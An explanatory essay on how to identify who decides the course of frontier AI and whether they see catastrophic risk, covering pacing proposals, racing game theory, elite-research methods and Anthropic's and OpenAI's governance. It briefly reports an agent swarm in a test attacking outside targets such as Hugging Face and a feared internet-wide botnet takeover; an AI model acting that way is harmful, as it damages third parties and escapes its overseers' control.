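# Who decides the course of advanced AI, and how to assess whether they see the danger and would cooperate

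## What is being assessed and why a few people matter

A small number of company executives, directors, officials and heads of state decide how fast the most capable AI systems arrive and what safeguards they have. Assessing these people means finding out who makes which decisions, how likely and how serious each thinks an AI catastrophe would be, and whether each would accept limits if rivals did too. This assessment became practical in 2026, above all on a Saturday in September when the leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

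### The danger and the proposed remedy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. General-purpose systems differ from older programs that only played chess or only read X-rays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, defines them as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. It sorts their risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market.

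Catastrophic risk is a narrower category, covering harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. It could come from misuse, such as an engineered pathogen, or from a malfunction known as loss of control, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. Researchers disagree about how plausible loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found such scenarios only weakly plausible but still recommended continued monitoring because models are becoming more autonomous. A leader who doubts the danger may therefore understand the evidence well, so an assessment of beliefs should not count scepticism as ignorance.

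Much of the worry in 2026 concerns recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes the full form as a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says the company has not reached it. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. People still chose which problems to pursue. If AI systems took over that job too, Anthropic expects computing power would set the pace of progress, and it warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as each model builds the next.

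By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the process was starting across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave a second reason for alarm: during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage he described, hundreds of billions of dollars, would not be a catastrophe in the sense above, but he expected the scale to grow.

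His remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make them behave as intended, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, but five months earlier Anthropic had said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are only just compatible, and they show why it is worth asking any leader exactly which measure he or she has in mind.

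### The decisions at stake

A company first starts a large training run, the weeks or months of computation on specialised chips that produce a new model. Someone must then decide whether the company's own staff may use the model, and this can happen before the public hears of it. For example, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026 about how much more they produced with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and the company disclosed Mythos on 7 April, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Internal use bears directly on recursive self-improvement because it includes the research behind the next model. The decision to allow internal use is also the one outsiders see least. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wants more transparency about internal deployment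 because he thinks democratic decisions are impossible without the information.

The next decision is whether to release the model to customers. Companies have usually treated this as their own choice, but according to Axios, the Mythos disclosure jolted the Trump administration into the role of gatekeeper. Companies also decide how to secure the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and whether to publish them. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model, and a company can't take them back after publishing them. Finally, a company can pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

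Other decisions belong to governments. They can restrict exports of the advanced chips that training requires, which slows a foreign rival but leaves companies at home free to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei wants the US Congress to pass, including the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Governments can also sign an international agreement, which demands more. Anthropic says that for a pause to be meaningful, several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, must stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped. It observes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

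### Four things that come apart

Discussions of these choices tend to confuse four separate facts about a person with one another. Control over a decision is whether the person's yes or no settles it. Recognition of danger is how likely and how serious the person believes an AI catastrophe to be. Willingness to cooperate is whether the person would accept limits on their own AI development as part of a joint arrangement, which in most cases depends on specified others accepting them too. Capacity to act is whether the person could carry out a choice against the board, investors, the law or a superior.

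Three invented cases show how people's beliefs about the danger, their actions and their willingness to cooperate can differ. A chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five but trains her next model as fast as she can because two rivals are doing the same. She acts like someone who thinks the danger is nonsense, yet she would sign a verifiable limit on all three companies tomorrow. The head of one rival company shares her fear but would refuse to sign because he trusts nobody else to build the technology safely. A trade minister regards talk of extinction as science fiction, but he would vote for an international cap on training runs because his country is behind and a cap would stop the gap from growing.

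A chief scientist who believes in the danger and favours limits, but has no vote on whether a training run starts, has recognition and willingness without control. A founder who approves every run has control, but he has little capacity to act if cancelling one would make investors revolt and the board replace him with someone who restarts it. A president might be able to end chip exports with a signature, without resistance from the courts or any party, and yet never have thought seriously about the danger.

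The same distinction applies to real statements. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. A few of them run companies, but most are closer to the chief scientist and could only ask. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a forecast of what China will do, and a person could believe it whether they rated the danger of AI high or low.

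### Muehlhauser's question

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts by people worried about it. He had several reasons for doubt. Intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who once thought AI was imminent had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly. AI might also arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

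Against this, Muehlhauser set out an argument for hope, which he did not endorse and whose basic structure he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument is that visible signals will probably precede advanced AI, that elites will then probably take safety measures, and that the outcome will then be fine. Elites did take such measures against asteroids, and they should act more readily on AI than on climate change because safety also serves their selfish interests. This route to a good outcome needs all three steps, so their probabilities multiply. With invented values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the product is only about 0.44. Muehlhauser gave more than a 10% chance to there being no visible signals, and he expected the safety measures to be insufficient anyway.

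Thirteen years later, the first step looks by far the strongest. The companies themselves now publish the warning signs. People disagree instead about whether leaders act on them and whether their actions are enough.

In his follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. Among the pessimists, the cryptographer Wei Dai expected elites to scramble to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late to matter. The philosopher Ken Taylor expected people to make a mess of AI because they make a mess of everything. On the other side, Anna Salamon of MIRI argued that a German atomic bomb would have benefited somebody, while an AI that killed everyone would benefit nobody, so people have a strong incentive to solve the problem together. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that developers would meet slightly easier control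 problems before the hardest ones, and that economic incentives would push them to solve each in turn.

Muehlhauser said that the collection did not represent any particular group and that he did not mean it as strong evidence. One commenter called the sampling "very locally biased". Another suspected that nobody on the list had ever met a politician. The second criticism is more serious, because these were opinions about decision-makers from people with little direct knowledge of them. According to a footnote, Muehlhauser had also removed a quotation from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky after discovering that other readers interpreted it differently. Even a sympathetic collector quoting a colleague could not be sure what a statement showed about the speaker's beliefs.

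### Whether individuals matter at all

The main objection to assessing individual leaders is that competition and institutions determine what happens, so different leaders in the same position would act much the same. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, made an early version of this argument. If the United States and China can each develop AI slowly or quickly, each may choose to go quickly whatever the other does, even though both would rather both go slowly than both go quickly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used for the AI companies' situation in July 2026.

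Whether the name fits depends on what the leaders believe, as a small model with invented numbers shows. Let mutual caution be worth 3 to a leader, winning a race alone 4, racing neck and neck 1, and being left behind 0. Let *c* be the loss she expects from the danger that racing creates, a loss that falls on everybody once anybody races. Her payoffs are then:

| Her choice | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
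|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 3 | −*c* |
| Race | 4 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

If *c* is below 1, racing pays better in both columns, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 1, going slowly becomes her best answer to a rival who goes slowly. She will still race against a rival who races, because 1 − *c* exceeds −*c* however large *c* is. Game theorists call this second game an assurance game, and in it the obstacle to restraint is distrust. Bessent's argument belongs entirely to the right-hand column, where fear of catastrophe changes nothing. In the left-hand column it changes everything. (The model assumes that a second racer adds no danger of its own. If she thinks it adds more than 1, she should slow down even alone.)

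Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, as a player in an assurance game would. But in the same text, it calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma.

Miller also compared private investors to gamblers at a horse race. If the world will end unless a particular horse wins, a rational gambler bets everything on her, even at poor odds, because money won't matter if she loses. This reasoning holds for someone whose bet doesn't affect the race. A small shareholder in an AI company is roughly in that position, but the chief executive of a leading company is not, because her decision changes the odds. The economist Robin Hanson dismissed Miller's assumptions as "quite extreme" without saying why.

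The leaders also create some of the competition themselves. Mowshowitz argues that when Anthropic races for the lead to set an example on safety, it causes other companies to race too.

Management researchers have disagreed for decades about whether organisations are inert and shaped by outside pressures, or whether executives' strategies shape results. Managerial discretion, the latitude of action open to a manager in a given situation, is a compromise between these views. Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), in *Managerial Discretion*, trace it to the industry, the organisation and the person. Growing markets and varied products widen discretion, while concentration, regulation, powerful suppliers and heavy capital spending narrow it. Frontier AI combines fast growth with what Axios calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, so it has features that push discretion in both directions.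 The theory should be used with some caution, because Wangrow and colleagues found that few studies had tried to validate it and that most measured discretion by industry alone, which would give every AI chief executive the same score. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) likewise treat how much, when and where top executives matter as a question for research.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether economic growth shifts when a country's leader changes, using deaths in office because their timing has nothing to do with the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's article about the study, also titled *Do Leaders Matter?*, they gathered data on 1,108 leaders from 130 countries, of whom 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents. Growth did shift, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. Seventy-seven deaths is a small sample, and economic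 growth is very different from AI policy. Still, the finding is evidence that outcomes depend partly on who holds the office, and it suggests assessing most carefully the leaders whom nobody can overrule.

The same person also has more discretion over some decisions than others, as Amodei's September plan shows. He has a lot of discretion over admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. Common limits among companies in democratic countries need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Limits that also bind China need governments on both sides, so Amodei's personal choice has very little effect on them.

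An assessor can check this for each decision by asking whose refusal would have stopped it and, where a leader chose against commercial pressure, whether the choice held. Altman's pause is some evidence that a chief executive can stop training at his own company. It is harder to tell how long he could have kept it stopped while his rivals carried on, and Anthropic thinks a lone pause would mostly change who is ahead.

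## Methods for finding out who decides

Social scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to find out who holds power in a city or country. Most of them look up who holds the top offices, ask well-informed people who matters, or trace whose wishes prevailed in particular decisions. Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, reduces these methods to three questions: who sits, who stands out, and who wins? Each method can produce a list of people who decide the course of AI, but with fairly predictable errors.

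In this debate, "power" usually has the meaning that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it in 1957. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl held that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get them to do something they would not otherwise do.

### Looking up offices

The positional method identifies decision-makers by their formal posts. In *The Power Elite*, Mills (1956) argued that corporate executives, military chiefs and political leaders together made the most important decisions in the United States, often in an uneasy coalition. He avoided the phrase "ruling class" because it assumes that an economic class also rules politically, which he thought researchers should have to show. Mills defined the elite by their position and considered it less important whether they used it, because their failure to decide can have greater consequences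 than the decisions they make. By this standard, a list of people who decide the course of AI should include a head of state even if they have given frontier AI almost no thought.

Hoffmann-Lange (2018), in *Methods of Elite Identification*, describes how to identify elites by the posts they hold. The researcher decides roughly how many people to include, chooses the sectors that matter, picks the most important organisations in each, identifies their top posts and finds out who holds them. A German study in 1995 covered 4,587 posts in 14 sectors, held by 3,941 people, some of whom had more than one post.

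A second researcher who applies the same criteria will find the same people, which is the method's great strength. But it offers no rule for where to stop, and it counts everybody equally. If a study covers 300 generals and 30 bankers, the typical person in it will look like a general, however influential the bankers are. The method also misses people whose influence comes from connections or from a reputation for being well informed. For example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz holds no public office, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), it is regularly the first outsider that top White House officials call about moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans.

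Lists of office-holders also go out of date. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that David Sacks, a key architect of the Trump administration's AI agenda, was stepping back from daily involvement, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, and that influence was passing to a broader group.

### Asking insiders

Floyd Hunter, a social worker in Atlanta, lost his job in 1948 for letting a presidential candidate give an anti-segregation speech in his agency's building. He went to graduate school to make sense of this, then came back to study how the city made policy. Domhoff's *Atlanta* describes his procedure, which became known as the reputational method. Hunter collected the names of 175 business, government, civic and society leaders. A panel of 14 knowledgeable professionals picked the top leaders, and he kept the 40 with the most votes. He then interviewed 27 of the 40, asking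 who the most important leaders were and how well they knew each other. He added the only five people from outside the list who received four or more nominations.

Most of Hunter's interviewees thought that a small number of businessmen ran the city. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the most important leader. But when Hunter asked who would be best to head a new policy committee, 21 of the 27 chose the chairman of Georgia Power & Light, because Coca-Cola's chairman was busy with state and national affairs. An assessor who asks AI insiders "who is powerful?" should expect the same gap between who is seen as most powerful and who would lead on a specific matter, and would do better to ask about a particular decision.

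Critics objected that the choice of the first informants, or the wording of the questions, could bias the results, and that a reputation might reflect newspaper publicity. M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist from the sceptical side, repeated the study some years later, and his list included 23 of Hunter's top 27. Domhoff, a firm supporter of Hunter, calls this a complete vindication, but the overlap shows only that reputations in Atlanta were stable. Jennings also found that most of the people with a reputation for influence had influenced at least one of the issues he studied, which is better evidence for the method. He concluded that the technique was neither infallible nor as misleading as its attackers insisted.

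The method works less well for a whole country. Hoffmann-Lange points out that only people who work in a policy field tend to know who matters in it, so a small panel may repeat a common impression of who has power. Fame makes this worse for AI, because far more people can name the chief executive of OpenAI than the official who signs chip export licences.

### Tracing decisions

Dahl called it a "remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously examined specific cases. He then did so himself in New Haven, Connecticut, on the issues of urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, according to Baldwin (Hoffmann-Lange counts four policy areas). His approach, the decisional method, was to reconstruct how people had made decisions in each area, using official records, newspapers, interviews and direct observation, and to count who had successfully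 started or vetoed a proposal.

Hoffmann-Lange reports that Dahl found 50 top leaders. Of these, 27 had influenced only one decision, only three had succeeded in more than one policy area, and only 11 were social or economic notables. Dahl concluded that different people prevailed on different issues and that no single elite ran the city.

The result depends on which decisions the researcher picks. A handful of cases may represent a city's limited range of policies, but they can't represent everything a national government does. The method can also credit the wrong person. A junior negotiator may appear to win an argument when he is only carrying out the wishes of a superior who never appears in the record. Sometimes the principal actors are organisations rather than individuals, as Edward Laumann and David Knoke found when they applied the method to American energy and health policy.

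Domhoff believes the three methods usually give about the same picture, and he cites a 1963 study of Dallas in which they all did. Hoffmann-Lange believes each method will identify a different elite, and she has more evidence. In a West German city, Franz Urban Pappi found a correlation of only 0.43 between people's reputation for power and their centrality in the communication network, so one measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. In Indonesia, Hicks and two colleagues used newspapers to find the 815 political figures whose names most often appeared alongside others. Only 22% of the senior office-holders on a separate list were among them. The methods should agree most where a few people run everything. Frontier AI involves several companies and governments, so the lists will probably differ.

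That is a reason to combine the three traditions, which Scott (2012) treats as complementary. One combination suits AI particularly well. John Higley and colleagues asked office-holders in the United States, Australia and West Germany to name the influential people they had dealt with on the national issue that had occupied them most in the past year. Most of the people named also held high office, but a few held no leadership position. The question is narrow enough for people to answer from experience, and it identifies people whom a list of posts would miss.

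### Keeping matters off the agenda

These methods assume that there is a decision to study. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that both Hunter's school and Dahl's had overlooked a second face of power, which people exercise by keeping an issue from ever coming up for a decision. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) called this nondecision-making and defined it as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. If nobody at an AI company may put "should we train this model at all?" on the board's agenda, a study of the board's votes will not identify whoever kept it off.

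A related problem is the political theorist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions". Bachrach and Baratz illustrate it with a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like. Congress passes them all, so he looks powerful even though he has no power over Congress. Similarly, a chief executive might propose only training runs that the largest investor is sure to accept, and the minutes would then show the chief executive winning every time.

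Baldwin thinks this criticism is unfair to Dahl. Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six measures of influence that Dahl used in New Haven, and Dahl had written about control of the agenda as early as 1953. This is a good defence of Dahl as a theorist, but it doesn't help a researcher whose evidence consists of recorded decisions.

It is harder to say how anyone could observe a decision that never happened. 

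*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the term "nondecision" fails to distinguish covert control by particular people from a general bias in the system, and that it does little for empirical research. The distinction matters when assessing individuals, because with a general bias there is no particular person to name. Theories of hidden power can also be impossible to disprove. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can say that hidden leaders do, and if those don't rule either, that others rule from behind them.

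A reasonable rule is to accept a claim of agenda control only where the control has left a trace, such as a withdrawn draft, a bill that never got a vote, or an employee who says a manager told her to drop the subject. Hunter found such traces through interviews. Atlanta's leaders tried out new policies over lunch and in private discussion groups, and often dropped an idea before the public heard of it if they expected resistance.

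Lukes (2012) describes a further form of power, in which the powerful shape what other people want, so that no conflict arises. If a company's staff have all come to see speed as obviously good, nobody has to overrule them. Lukes asks how an observer could tell such acceptance from genuine acceptance. An assessor can seldom answer that for a particular person, so it is safer to leave this form of power out when listing decision-makers.

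### Stakeholders and veto players

In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a theory of stakeholder salience, the priority managers give to competing claims. Salience depends on whether managers think a stakeholder has power to impose its will, legitimacy (others see the claim as proper) and urgency (the claim is pressing and matters greatly to those making it). Managers respond at once to a stakeholder with all three. A stakeholder with only power is called "dormant", and one with legitimacy and urgency but no power is called "dependent" because it needs somebody else to take up its cause.

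The employees who signed the July statement on pacing look dependent in this sense, since they asked the US government to act. If enough of them threatened to resign together, they would gain power and move into the top class. The theory accounts for such changes well, but it predicts whom managers will listen to, which is different from who decides.

The power-interest grid is a simpler tool that project managers use. It sorts people by how much power they have over a project and how much interest they take in it, and attaches advice to each of the four boxes:

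| | Low interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|
| High power | Keep satisfied | Manage closely |
| Low power | Monitor | Keep informed |

For AI, the box to watch is high power and low interest, where an indifferent president would go. The grid has a serious flaw here because it doesn't show what people want. A senator who wants to slow AI down and one who wants to speed it up would land in the same box if both were powerful and very interested.

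The political scientist George Tsebelis uses a stricter test, which counts only those whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He calls each such person or body a veto player, here called a veto holder. Change is possible only if every veto holder prefers the same alternative to the status quo. Adding a veto holder can reduce the number of such alternatives but never increase it.

Suppose companies now make their largest training run four times as big each year, and each veto holder prefers rates closer to his or her ideal. One wants the runs to double each year and would accept any rate between zero and four. Another wants them to triple and would accept any rate between two and four. These two could agree on three. A third, whose ideal is five, would accept only rates between four and six. If her agreement is also required, the rate stays at four.

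An assessor has to establish what happens if nobody agrees to anything, which matters as much as the list of names. If companies may train unless someone stops them, each additional person who can veto restrictions makes a slowdown less likely. If the law instead required a licence for each large training run, any of those people could block a run by withholding consent.

### Counting votes

When members of a body hold unequal numbers of votes, as shareholders do, a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to their power. The Banzhaf index measures how often each member's votes can change the outcome. A coalition is winning if it has enough votes to pass a motion, and a member is critical if the coalition would lose without them. A member's index is the number of winning coalitions in which they are critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all members.

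Suppose that A has 50 votes, B has 30 and C has 20, and that a motion needs 51. No one can win alone, and B and C together have only 50. That leaves three winning coalitions:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | A and B |
| A and C | 70 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A has three of the five critical positions, and B and C have one each, so their power is 60, 20 and 20 per cent. B has the same power as C, despite having 50 per cent more votes. A also has a veto, because nothing passes without A.

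Small changes can have large effects on power. If A sells a single vote to C, the holdings become 49, 30 and 21. Any two holders can now win together, so A loses its veto and each holder has a third of the power. If the holdings stay at 50, 30 and 20 but the rules require 75 votes, A and B must both agree, so each has half the power and C has none.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which real people rarely make true. If B and C are siblings who always vote together, they form a bloc of 50 that can stop A just as A can stop them, and power under the 51-vote rule is evenly split. The index therefore describes the rules, and an assessor must find out separately who is allied with whom and what they want. (Forecasting models that weight people's positions by their influence try to add this.)

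### A procedure for a single AI decision

The assessor needs to pick one decision and describe it narrowly, for instance whether a certain company will publish the weights of its next model this year, because "Who controls AI?" is too broad a question for any of these methods. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, defines key decisions as choices that directly affect whether advanced AI turns out well and that are hard to reverse. This definition is a useful test for which decisions to pick, and publishing weights clearly meets it.

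The assessor then lists everyone who can propose the decision, approve it, block it, pay for it or reverse it, and cites a document for each entry. For an invented company that is considering a very expensive training run, the list might begin like this:

| Role | Who holds it | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Head of research | Internal planning policy |
| Approve | Chief executive, and the board above a spending limit | Bylaws and the board's delegation of authority |
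| Block | The board's safety committee | Committee charter |
| Fund | Investors and a cloud provider | Financing agreement and computing contract |
| Reverse | Chief executive, or a court | Bylaws and statute |

Using the documents keeps rumour out. The assessor should mark any entry that rests only on what insiders say, and date every entry because people change jobs. One person may fill several roles. A cloud provider that never attends a meeting may still be able to stop the training run by withholding chips.

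Documents show what people are allowed to do, but not whether they could do it in practice. So the last step is to test the list against a past case, preferably one the assessor did not use in drawing it up. Crises make good tests because, as Domhoff notes, accidents, scandals and leaked memos tend to expose who has power. If somebody who changed the outcome is missing from the list, the list is incomplete. If somebody tried to use a listed power and failed, the list overstates that person's power. The case gives little evidence about whether a person could have used a power they never tried to use.

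In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. A list of decision-makers drawn only from the company's legal documents would have correctly shown that the board could dismiss him. It would have missed the employees, who helped reverse the decision without any formal right to do so. The list should include them for choices about who leads the company, but this case doesn't show whether they could also stop a training run.

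Compliance alone does not show that the person who gave an order or made a request had power. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he believes that soldiers should obey sentries, the gun made no difference and the sentry exercised no power. Likewise, if a company delays a model after an official asks it to, the assessor should find out whether the company already wanted to delay.

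### Existing maps of AI influence

Several organisations have already mapped influence over AI, mostly for other purposes. In May 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduced an interactive AI Influence Map that covers wealthy companies, lobbyists and the money they spend in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes its subject as "who is trying to shape the rules governing the technology." A firm can spend heavily and still lose, so a map of who is trying to shape the rules doesn't show who succeeds. It also reveals little about choices that no rule governs, such as whether a company lets its own researchers use a new model.

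Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) reports that AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both set new highs for their own federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. A separate Bloomberg Government analysis, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, used lobbying disclosure filings. Filings are good evidence of who pays whom, but they may not show that a chief executive calls the president every month.

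*Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project still in a pre-launch test version, is broader. It covers 12 categories, from frontier companies and chip makers to unions, journalists and philanthropies. It is also meant to record where each person or group stands on AI governance, which would help in judging their willingness to cooperate. But it includes anyone with the "potential" to shape American policy, a very low bar, and the public can suggest names, so it may favour people who are already well known. Its organisers also hope to build a new partnership for AI governance from the people they map. The project does not cover China's leaders.

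*Advanced AI governance* has the widest scope. It lists companies, chip suppliers, governments, standards bodies, international organisations and campaigners, along with the levers each type of actor could use, such as a board's authority to pause research. It does not rank them, on the grounds that their importance differs hugely between worldviews. It names organisations far more often than people. For example, it identifies China's State Council as important but not who in it would decide.

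Parts of the review are also out of date. It lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the American government's levers, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. It also gives Intel 62% of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip that trains most frontier models, and Nvidia only 20%. Those figures make sense if they include the basic graphics chips inside ordinary computers, but anyone who used them to work out who could cut off the supply of AI chips would wrongly start with Intel.

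## Who controls decisions at the frontier AI companies

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what to build. A director who objects to a training run can't cancel it alone. She needs a majority of the board to overrule the chief executive or replace him. Several frontier AI companies have changed this arrangement, so an assessor needs to find out who can order a halt at each, and who can dismiss a chief executive who ignores the order.

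### Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before the sale, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
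|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

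Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four in office in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors and choose new trustees themselves.

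Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, which the founders can win with their single share. In the earlier example of the Banzhaf index, a holder with 50 of 100 votes still needed a partner. With 50.1%, the founders need no partner, so they have all the power in a general vote and public shareholders have none. The seven founders are Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president), Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them control the share. If no majority of them can agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share lapses if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days.

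Accounts differ on whether the trust can block company decisions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says it can. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Most likely, the trustees can't cancel a training run themselves, but they can install four directors who can outvote the other three and then instruct or dismiss Amodei. That would take time, which may be why the charter in force before the IPO required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the trustees request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

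The trust also has to keep its board seats filled to hold its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of its four seats was empty in early October because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the charter let Amodei, the chief executive, break ties. Until the trustees replaced Kreps, Amodei and the other two shareholder directors could have defeated the trust's directors on any matter where he had no conflict of interest.

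It is harder to say who at Anthropic decides whether to release a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found no clear answer in the company's prospectus, and reports that the law scholar Kevin Frazier hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, left such decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in October as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Amodei probably decides in practice unless the directors intervene.

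It is unclear whether the trustees would recognise a reason to intervene. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics, but none of the four trustees is primarily an AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and he reads the filing as letting the founders overrule it if the employees agree. Fortune (2026) reported that, before the flotation, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The trust can therefore check Amodei if he acts alone, but it is a much weaker check on the founders and staff acting together.

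### OpenAI

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation with a body meant to protect its mission, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation has held 26% of the company's shares since October 2025, but it can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft received 27%, and other investors and employees hold about 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

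Stokel-Walker describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That power comes from an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), which also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

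This is a much clearer veto than any that Anthropic has published. It explicitly covers releases, but the committee's authority over training or internal use is less definite. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the committee oversees safety processes in both development and deployment, but says it only "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

Their doubt is reasonable, because most of the people who would exercise the foundation's powers also sit on the company's board. The California agreement bars the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from doing so. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. His optimism about solving control problems in turn was among the views Muehlhauser collected in 2013. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for directors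 on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The arrangement could also change. A legal scholar told Fortune in June that OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

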